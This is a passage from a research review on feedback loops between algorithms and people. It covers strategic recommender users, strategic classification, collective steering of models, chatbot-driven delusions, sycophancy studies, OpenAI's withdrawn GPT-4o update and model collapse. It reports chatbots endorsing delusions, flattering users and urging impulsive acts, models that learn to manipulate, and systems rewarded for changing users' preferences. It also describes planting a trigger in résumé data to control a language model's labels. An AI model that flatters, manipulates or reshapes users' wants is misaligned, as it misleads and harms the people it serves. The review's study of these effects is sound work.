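| Personal recommendations will follow | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Likes and dislikes count more | +2.9 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Listening time counts more | −3.0 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The first row compares participants who expected recommendations with those who didn't. The other two rows compare participants given each description with those given no information. Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered more rated 11.7 songs on average, while those told about listening time rated 6.4. Participants who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, apparently so that they could rate more songs.

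Participants may have pressed "like" more often after hearing that likes mattered because they thought the researchers wanted them to. This explains less well why they pressed it less often after hearing about listening time, since that description didn't mention likes. It also explains less well why other clicks, which no one had mentioned, rose when people expected recommendations. People who used music recommenders more than once a week responded more strongly to the promise of recommendations, with 4.7 extra ratings compared with 1.5 for everyone else, presumably because they had more to gain from good recommendations.

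In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of participants described strategic behavior on real platforms, 28 percent described none, and the other answers were unclear. These shares are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the 47 percent figure has a standard deviation of 19 points. One participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk. Another left videos playing in an empty room to be "purposefully unpredictable". Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

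Such behavior can mislead a platform that compares two algorithms. Cen and colleagues point out that users may press "like" more often under a new algorithm because they are trying to correct its recommendations. A platform that counted likes would then choose the algorithm its users found worse.

### Buying books to get into school

The listener wants the service to learn her taste, or at least the part of it she wants more of. An applicant for a loan or a school place wants a yes, whether or not it is the right decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modeled this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a rule f that gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant sees the rule and can change his data from x to y at a cost c(x, y). He chooses y to maximize

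f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more to the Contestant than rejection, so he changes his data only if doing so gets him accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for his original data.

Their example is a school that knows children do better if their parents own many books. Suppose ten families own 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190 books, and that children do well if the family originally had more than 100. Admission is worth 2 to a family and each additional book costs 0.05, so a family will buy fewer than 40. If the school requires 100 books, the families with 70 and 90 buy enough to qualify, and the school admits two children it didn't want. If it requires 140, the family with 90 would have to spend 2.5, which is more than admission is worth, so it buys none. The families with 110 and 130 buy 30 and 10 books, and the school makes the right decision about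 all ten children.

The stricter rule is accurate, but it doesn't reduce the waste. Families buy 40 unread books under either rule, though under the stricter one the buyers are families whose children deserved admission anyway.

For costs of this simple form, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. They also tested it on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what it costs spammers to change a message. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. For costs in general, computing a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can find even a local optimum, which is a rule that no small change would improve.

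This model of self-interest already includes second-order observation in Luhmann's sense. The school chooses 140 because it has considered how families see its rule, and families buy books because they have considered how the school sees them. The two approaches are therefore compatible here, and the formal one also gives the number of books.

### How small a group can be

A single user can change what a system decides about her but can hardly change the model itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis, studied listeners who deliberately alter their playlists to influence a music recommender. One altered playlist has little effect, but enough people with a shared goal can steer the recommendations. Participants need little technical skill, and their organizers can gather the necessary information from the web. The thesis left an app for coordinating participants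 to future work.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group has to be. Let α be the group's share of the population. Each member adds a signal to her data, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, and attaches the label the group wants, such as "web developer". The firm trains on everyone's data, and its classifier gives each input the label that is most common for it. Success, S(α), is the chance that a random person who adds the signal will then get the desired label. If the signal appears in a share ξ (xi) of ordinary data, then

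S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

The group succeeds by outnumbering everyone else whose data contain the signal, so it can be smaller when the signal is rare. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the symbol, a group of one person in 1,000 succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. If one résumé in 100 contains it, the group needs about 9 percent of the population for the same guarantee. These guarantees apply when the firm's classifier is perfect for its data. They are weaker for an imperfect classifier, and in 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected their calculation of how much weaker.

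The researchers tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that tagged each résumé with up to ten skills. In some of the 25,000 training résumés, they put a rare dash after every 20 words and changed the labels to the target skill. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5 percent, was enough to control the model's output consistently. Freelancers may not be able to change the labels, though. When the researchers changed only the text, they had to alter about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1 and 5 percent of the total. The model then listed the skill, but not reliably as its first choice. Longer training made the model easier to steer, because it learned the planted pattern better.

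The researchers edited the résumés themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that freelancers would cooperate. Nor did the simulated firm search for strange symbols. Hardt and colleagues discuss cooperation using a simple condition. If joining costs c and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit, joining pays only when

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, people gain by joining once the success rate is above 40 percent. But in the résumé scheme, anyone who hears about the dash can use it when applying for work without having helped to plant it. Such a person gets nearly the full benefit as an outsider (γ is close to 1) and doesn't gain by joining. A group may therefore have to keep its signal secret to retain its members.

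A label benefits the group only if it affects income. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that when a platform promotes the people its model selects, a member's average gain is at least the success rate times the value of promotion. If promotion adds $50 to a freelancer's revenue and the signal works 90 percent of the time, the average gain is at least $45. The group thus uses the platform's performative power, its ability to change outcomes through its predictions, for its own benefit.

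Several groups may also target the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extend the theory to groups with different goals. The result depends on the groups' sizes and how closely their goals align. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), members pool their data to learn which strategy will work. The paper concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, presumably because the same share of users there means more members and more data.

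### When people are wrong about the system

The original model of strategic classification assumes that applicants know the rule. Suppose the school requires 140 books but the families believe it requires 120. The family with 90 books buys 30, the family with 110 buys 10, and the school rejects both. The family with 130 thinks it already qualifies and buys nothing, so the school rejects it too. The school is now wrong about two of the ten children, and families have again bought 40 books for nothing.

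Each family still chose what was best for it, given what it believed, so an existing model of self-interest can include mistaken beliefs by replacing the true rule with the one people believe applies. Cen and colleagues build this into their definition of a strategic user. Researchers on strategic classification have also noticed the gap between the true rule and the believed one. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) cites a paper called "Strategic classification in the dark" and another that combines theory with user studies.

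Such a model has to take people's beliefs about the algorithm as given, whereas the idea of second-order observation at least leads a researcher to ask where those beliefs came from. In the music experiment, people who got no information about the algorithm pressed "like" and "dislike" more often than people who were told about listening time. They seem to have assumed from other platforms that these buttons matter. In several survey answers, people complained of being "pigeonholed", which suggests that they picture the algorithm as sorting them into types. Luhmann's theory directs researchers to look for distinctions like this one, but it doesn't predict which one a person will use. A listener who thinks the service counts likes and one who thinks it counts minutes are both second-order observers, but they behave differently.

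Self-interest doesn't explain one result of the experiment well. Participants who expected no recommendations had nothing to gain from adapting, so the algorithm's description should have affected them less than the others. Cen and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind. They suggest that people who are used to influencing real platforms may have adapted out of habit. Participants may also have wanted to be understood correctly even though nothing depended on it, or to help the researchers. Second-order observation doesn't require a reward, so it is compatible with all three explanations and can't distinguish between them.

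An experiment on a real platform could separate the effect of users' beliefs from the effect of rewards. Researchers would ask users what they think the platform records, then tell a random half the truth. They would also switch off personal recommendations for a random half of each group and tell those users so. If learning the truth changed behavior only among users who still had recommendations, self-interest would be enough to explain the change. The school could find its families' mistake without an experiment, because two families would arrive with exactly 120 books, a number that has no significance in the school's rule.

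## Language models that change the text and feedback they learn from

A chat assistant's answers can return to it as input in three ways. Within seconds, they return as part of the conversation, which the program processes again before producing its next answer. After weeks or months, they return as user ratings, when the developer trains a new version to write more of what users liked. After a year or more, they may also return as training text, once people have published what the assistant wrote or begun to write like it.

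| Loop | Time for one round | What returns to the model | What filters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Seconds or minutes | The exchange so far, including the model's own answers | The user, who decides what to take up, question or ignore |
| Ratings | Weeks or months | Thumbs up, thumbs down and choices between answers | Who bothers to rate, the weight the developer gives to ratings, and tests before release |
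| Published text | A year or more | Web pages, papers, posts and transcripts | What people edit and publish, and what developers keep for training |

Only ratings and published text change the model's parameters. During a conversation the parameters stay fixed, and earlier messages influence later replies through the growing transcript. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentions 1.2 billion weekly users, so a habit that affects one user in 10,000 would reach 120,000 people a week.

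### Four kinds of influence in a conversation

Some people have come to believe, after long exchanges with a chatbot, that they had made it sentient. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, asked whether the chatbots had influenced such people or only echoed them. They collected 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, whom they found through media contacts and a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. A language model labeled 15 percent of the users' messages and 29 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

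The researchers fitted a model in which a delusional message from either side of the conversation makes later ones from both sides more likely. Each of these influences fades at its own rate. A strength of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Strength left after three turns |
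|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbots, but this influence had nearly disappeared after three turns. The influence of the chatbots' earlier answers on their later ones lasted longest. Averaged over the conversations, it was also the strongest of the four influences and roughly tripled the odds of another delusional answer, probably because a chatbot takes its own answers as input and continues in a similar way.

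The model has the form of von Foerster's two coupled machines, each with a memory and each adjusting the other, but it also estimates the strength of each influence. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs much worse. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. If a user's state of mind changed overnight, the messages on both sides could change with it. The labeling program also saw the three messages before each one it labeled, which may have made neighboring labels more alike than the messages were. The 19 people came to the study because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often such conversations happen.

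### Evidence that always agrees

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed that it can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. The user assumes that the assistant draws its examples from the world, but it picks them to fit the hypothesis they have just typed.

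Suppose 200 people ask an assistant whether a diet works. If it does, 80 percent of those who try it lose weight, and if it doesn't, 20 percent do. All 200 start undecided, but 100 happen to phrase their question as if the diet worked and 100 as if it didn't. The diet doesn't work. An assistant that told each person about one randomly chosen case would lower the average belief in the diet from 50 to 32 percent. A sycophantic assistant picks cases to fit the question, so average belief rises to 68 percent in the first group and falls to 32 percent in the second, which leaves the overall average at 50. After many more cases, half the people are almost certain that the diet works and half that it doesn't, although every case they heard about may have been real.

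Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was "three even numbers". Over three rounds, they typed a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got another sequence from an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| How the assistant chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
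|---|---|---|
| At random among even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Most people who got random sequences also failed, but they could tell that they had failed. In a fifth group, the researchers told the assistant to praise participants but gave it no instructions about sequences. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule, so praise did no visible harm beyond that already done by the choice of examples. The evidence on confidence is less reliable than it appears in the table, because 16 percent of the random group left without giving a final rating, compared with 2 percent of the group whose guesses the assistant confirmed. The puzzle was also a five-minute task, and participants had nothing at stake.

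In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight turns. Afterward, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends.

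In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant every other day became no more certain of their views than people who talked to the neutral one. Two further experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with a reply that told people they were wrong, so some of the gap they found may come from the effect of criticism.

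People's feelings about one another did change over the three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent about as much time with other people. They also felt more understood by the assistant as the weeks went on. Because it kept no memory of earlier sessions, this change must have occurred in the users.

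### Most of the way around a training loop

The model's parameters stayed the same in all of these studies. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, added a training step between two groups of people. They used an image network, not a language model, and a task with a known correct answer.

Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgments, and it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time. Fifty new participants then judged faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's answer rose from 50 percent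 at the start to 61 percent in the last of six blocks.

The network exaggerated the bias because the judgments were noisy. If labels are random and 53 percent of them are "sad", a program is right most often by always answering "sad". The network did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on such labels. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight bias toward "sad", its own bias stayed at 3 points.

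People did not amplify the bias in this way. A group that learned from the first participants' judgments answered "more sad" 55 percent of the time, statistically no different from 53 percent, and people who then saw that group's answers did not drift. Participants changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the network, compared with 11 percent of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented the network as a person, the drift ended at 55 percent instead of 61.

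Other experiments in the series show that the influence can also make people more accurate. Participants estimated what share of moving dots were going to the right, first alone and then alongside an algorithm. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their upward bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally strong. In a last experiment, participants saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of them of white men. Seeing these pictures raised the rate at which participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager from 32 to 38 percent.

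In the face experiment, a tilt of 3 points in the first group became an average tilt of 6 in the last group, and 11 by the end. If every further round multiplied the tilt again, unbiased judgment would be an unstable fixed point, and the slightest tilt would grow until it reached some limit, as in the clip queue whose viewers watched a clip and a half for each one queued. But nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers, so the experiment did not complete the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the bias lasts. The first group's tilt fell from 7 points to 2 with practice when no machine was involved, which gives some reason to expect the bias to fade.

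### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Conversations also influence the ratings used to train models, which creates a slower feedback loop. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A developer that trained on such choices could expect its model to become more sycophantic, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

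The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains an assistant by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

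A small example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total as long as thumbs carry less than 40 percent of the weight. If they start at 10 percent and two separate changes each add 20 points, either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. Engineers who tested each change separately would see nothing wrong. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

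The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the staff clearly saw the problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had tested the update beforehand. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it, and the company decided to go ahead.

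That trial was a poor check for flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of ratings to training. If flattery earns approval, a model trained on approval will flatter more and also do better in the trial. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval, and OpenAI had no measurement to compare it with.

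In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Using longer-term feedback may not help by itself. In the three-week study, users of the sycophantic assistant felt more understood over time, so later ratings might have favored flattery even more. Optimizing for later ratings also creates an incentive to change the people who give them, and language models trained with simulated users have already learned to manipulate. OpenAI also made more direct promises to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the numbers look good.

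The fault persisted after those promises. GPT-5.1, the model in the number puzzle, came out later, and without any instruction to agree, it raised people's confidence in wrong guesses about as much as the version the researchers had told to confirm every guess.

### Refitting a model to its own output

The loop through published text can degrade models even if people don't change. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. They called the result model collapse. Rare things disappear from the output first, and eventually it hardly varies.

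The simplest case is a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from a curve with a variance of 1, calculate their average and variance, draw 100 new numbers from the curve with that average and variance, and repeat. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the center of the curve they came from. With n numbers per round, the expected variance therefore shrinks each time by the factor

1 − 1/n

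With 100 numbers, 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. A standard correction (dividing by n − 1 instead of n) keeps the expected variance at 1, but the variance still shrinks in a typical run. A variance that rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent ends up 1 percent lower, and such losses compound. The expected value stays at 1 only because the variance becomes very large in a few rare runs.

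Meanwhile, in the uncorrected version, each round shifts the center of the curve by a random amount whose variance is 1/n of the curve's current variance. Over all rounds, these shifts add up to a variance of 1. The process ends at a single value, typically about as far from the original center as one number picked at random from the original curve. Phrases can disappear in a similar way. A phrase that occurs in one of every 1,000 documents has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample won't learn it.

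Shumailov and colleagues also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on its predecessor's output. The models got worse at predicting the real text, but only slightly when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't throw away old data. They showed that if each generation of a linear model replaces the training data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching 100 times the first model's error after 100 rounds. If each generation instead adds its output to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's. The hundredth batch makes up a hundredth of the data, so it contributes only a ten-thousandth as much squared error as the first. Experiments with language and image models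 showed a similar pattern.

Both results fit into performative prediction. Suppose a share α of the training data comes from the current model and the rest from people it doesn't influence. If the people's average is μ and the model's is θ, the average of the data is

(1 − α)μ + αθ

The slope is α, and when it is below 1, retraining moves the model back toward μ. At α = 1 every model is a fixed point, so the random errors from each round accumulate. If fresh human data makes up a tenth of every batch, the squared error of the average levels off at about five times that of a single round.

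The reply therefore rules out unlimited decline wherever developers keep human text in the training data. Machine text may still do harm, since a bounded error can be larger than the error before it was added. The calculation also depends on a supply of text from people whom the model hasn't influenced.

### When people start to sound like the model

The supply of human language that language models haven't influenced may be shrinking. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analyzed transcripts of academic talks and podcasts. They found that soon after ChatGPT's release, people began to say words it uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more frequently. Some conference speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write, but that is a less likely explanation for the increase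 in conversational podcasts.

Even if a developer filtered out every machine-written page, the remaining text would still contain some habits that people picked up from the model. Text from before ChatGPT doesn't have these habits, but it contains nothing about the years since. So far the evidence is about vocabulary, and someone who learned to say "delve" from a model hasn't necessarily adopted an opinion from it.

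The word counts also have no control group, because everyone lives in a world with ChatGPT. Researchers could get around this by randomizing words instead of people. A developer would pick 100 pairs of near-synonyms and toss a coin for each pair to decide which word the assistant should favor. If the favored words then became more common in recorded speech relative to their partners, fashion and news could not explain the change, because they should affect both groups of words alike. If the assistant doubled its use of a word and people raised theirs by 2 percent, the developer would have a first estimate of this loop's strength.

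In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn what people believe, repeat it with added authority, and then learn it again from what people write, until opinions lose their variety and false ones may become fixed. They showed the effect in simulations. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they also found that the diversity of what users wrote dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but because the researchers could not assign versions at random, the drop may also have come from new versions attracting different users or new kinds of tasks.

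Lock-in and sycophancy have different effects, though they are easy to confuse. If 60 people believe one thing and 40 another, a sycophantic assistant repeats each person's own belief, so the split stays at 60 to 40 and everyone grows more confident. An assistant that gives everyone the most common belief, as the face network did with noisy labels, moves the 40 toward the 60, and the next model learns from a more uniform public. A survey could tell the two apart by measuring how much people disagree and how sure they are. Assistants may do both, flattering people on personal matters and repeating the common view on everything else.

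### Descriptions that train what they describe

Some of the text that models learn from is about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model learns to behave the way its training text describes AI. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the number of artificial documents about AI systems that act well or badly. In tests, the models chose harmful actions more often when trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 45 to 9 percent. The later training that turns a model into an assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them.

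This is good evidence for one half of a loop, the effect of text on behavior. The researchers wrote the documents for the experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the real text about AI is a response to what models have done, or how strongly that text affects the much larger models that companies sell. The other half of the loop is the effect of behavior on text. When a chatbot misbehaves, people write articles about it, and any of those articles could be used to train its successors.

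### Which loops have a map

Of all these loops, model collapse is the easiest to analyze with performative prediction. The distribution map is the model's own output mixed with a known share of other text, and a developer can generate that output at will. Samples are therefore easy to collect, which is the condition Kehrenberg and colleagues set for repeated retraining. The calculation no longer works once people start to sound like the model.

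A company could estimate the map for ratings because it controls the model, keeps the logs and can assign versions to users at random. The map would have to account for users' past exposure, since people who have spent three weeks with a flattering assistant may rate the next one differently. A useful experiment would give two groups different assistants for some months and then have both rate the same set of answers. OpenAI's accounts of the April episode show that ratings changed the model, but they describe no such test of whether the model had changed the people who rated it.

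The theory fits conversations less well because it is about retraining, and the model isn't retrained during a conversation. Mehta and colleagues estimated something closer to the transition map that Brown and colleagues added to the theory, with the model held fixed and the state changing. Their estimates cover 19 people and mostly one generation of chatbots. Nobody knows how the four strengths would change under another model, which a developer would need to know before releasing one.

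No usable map currently exists for speech, beliefs or text about AI. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts in data that a model causes from shifts with outside causes, such as an aging population. Published text contains both, and they are hard to separate because several companies contribute to the text at once and there is only one history to observe. The coin tosses over synonyms would separate them for words, but it is hard to see how a company could ethically do the same with political or moral beliefs.

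Second-order cybernetics applies to all of these loops, but for most of them it provides only a description. A recent example is Johnson's framework of "Machine–Society–Human Loops", which traces how models, people and institutions shape one another's values. She presents it as a descriptive method for evaluating AI, and researchers can use it as a reminder to look at the users and the company as well as the output. But it does not give the half-life of a delusion or the share of human text that would keep a model from collapsing. Von Foerster's equations for two coupled machines have the right form for a conversation, but every number in the table of influences had to come from the chat logs.

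Second-order cybernetics comes closest to making a prediction when the text is about AI. If observers belong to the system they describe, then publishing a description of how models behave should change how later models behave, and the experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this. An engineer who thought of training text only as a source of facts and grammar might not have looked for the effect. But the theory doesn't predict the direction of the change. Later models can learn from written complaints about GPT-4o's flattery that AI systems flatter people, but OpenAI also read those complaints and promised to test for sycophancy before its next release.

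## Choosing goals when the system changes what people want

A video site's recommender has shown a viewer home repair clips for a year, and she is glad to have discovered the subject. A year ago, she wanted to spend less time watching videos. The engineers must decide whether to keep the recommender. The usual advice is to build whatever satisfies people's preferences, but her current preferences favor the recommender and her earlier ones count against it. More data about her preferences would not settle the question, because the engineers already know both.

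### Eight ways to score a changed person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a formal model. In the standard model of a system that acts step by step, the system takes an action a in a state s and earns a reward. The new model adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her tastes, beliefs and moods. (Here θ describes a person, not a recommender's parameters.) The system's action can change both states, with probability

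T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so a person can welcome an action under one θ and hate it under another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original self. The original Bob scores each showing at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at +100. Suppose both score doing nothing at 0 and the system acts five times, starting with the original Bob. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, showing the theories every time totals −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so the system should convert him. If all five steps are scored by the original Bob's preferences, the total is −500, so the system should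 leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last two columns of the table follow from the numbers above.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob starts as his original self | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at that step | Converts him | Keeps him converted |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Converts him | Keeps him converted |
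| Initial | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him converted |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Shows theories once, then stops |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Lets him change back |
| Myopic | Bob's at that step, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Keeps him converted |
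| Privileged | Those of the version the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version must do at least as well as without the system | Leaves him alone | Lets him change back |

Training a recommender by reinforcement learning approximates the real-time objective, because it adds up clicks that each reflect the user's state at the time. Training a chat assistant on people's ratings resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Both training methods reward the system for converting Bob.

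Scoring by initial preferences keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one, so it is less safe than it looks. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial wish would make him a poet and keep him one, even though, as a poet, he scores every step at −10.

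The cautious objectives have the opposite fault. Suppose the system can offer exercises that a patient hates at first but later values, and the scores are the same as in the previous example. Under Constrained real-time and ParetoUD, the system would withhold the exercises, just as it withheld the theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to tell good influence from bad.

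ParetoUD (UD for "unambiguous desirability") is the only one of the eight that guarantees no version of the person is worse off than without the system. Often the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all. It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a video site, since even a chronological list affects what people watch.

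Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Converting Bob benefits the system only from the third step, so a system that plans two steps ahead gains nothing by it. But clickbait benefits the system immediately and loses users' trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead would have a reason to avoid it.

### What a purpose is for

In the interview that followed his Paris address, von Foerster questioned the idea of purpose rather than offering a ninth objective. He asked, "What is the purpose of 'purpose'?" because he worried that people can use a purpose to excuse any means of reaching it. He wanted them to ask instead, "Do the means justify the end?" For Bob, this means asking whether the way he became a conspiracy theorist gives anyone a reason to count his +100, which an objective that only adds up scores can't take into account.

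Von Foerster also held that people can truly decide only questions that are undecidable in principle. The answer to any other question follows from the framework in which someone asks it. Where nothing forces the answer, people are free to choose and therefore responsible for what they choose. His own example, the origin of the universe, is a poor one because astronomers have evidence about it. A better example is whether to count what Bob wanted before the system changed him or what he wants afterward. Carroll and colleagues find no neat answer to that question, even when they assume complete knowledge of both reward functions.

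He described two ways of avoiding this responsibility. In a hierarchy, everyone can say someone else told them to do it. Under the rule of objectivity, observers leave themselves and their responsibility out of their descriptions. An engineer who explains that the new recommender scored better on the metric may be doing both, because somebody had to choose a row of the table before the metric existed.

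According to von Foerster, an outside observer tells others "Thou shalt", while a participant can only say "I shall". His rule for the participant was to act always "so as to increase the number of choices." If this rule is applied to designers, they may not decide that viewers ought to like cooking videos, but they must keep those videos where viewers can find them. A system can't satisfy the rule just by changing what viewers want, because the rule doesn't mention preferences.

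### Goals that both sides can revise

The cybernetician Gordon Pask studied how two parties can settle on goals together. *The Architecture of Conversation Theory* (Pangaro, 1989) explains Pask's distinction between two kinds of interaction. In an "it-referenced" interaction, one process controls another and treats it as an object without choice. In an "I/you" interaction, both parties have a say in the outcome. Each tells the other about its goal and its method, and the listener infers the higher goal behind them and checks whether the method fits the stated goal. A site that promises videos people will value but trains on clicks fails this check, and a viewer who notices may infer a different higher goal, such as selling advertisements.

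*Conversation and Design* (2023) describes an early machine of this kind, the typing trainer SAKI. The typist's performance and the machine's goals "intermingle", producing exercises that neither had set in advance. *Instructions and Design and Conversation* (2008) argues more generally that people in an effective conversation negotiate their goals as well as their beliefs.

Most recommenders change how they pursue their goal, but not the goal itself. The video site changes the clips to suit the viewer, but it has no button that lets her say she wants to learn to cook by summer and then watch less. If it did, the site could show her that she mostly clicks on repair clips and let her choose whether it should follow her stated goal or her clicks.

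Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her some. Their eight objectives differ in how they rank her earlier and later preferences, but none requires the assistant to ask her anything. Pask's approach suggests that the assistant should ask Alice, when she makes the first request, what to do if she changes her mind.

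A conversation is a weak safeguard, though, if one side can steer the other. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to disempower the user, for example by validating a belief in persecution or by scripting personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Such potential became more common over time, and users rated interactions with more of it higher. A user's agreement to a goal may therefore result from the system's influence. Alice's first answer is better evidence than her later one only if the assistant had not influenced her before she gave it.

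### What a viewer could get to see

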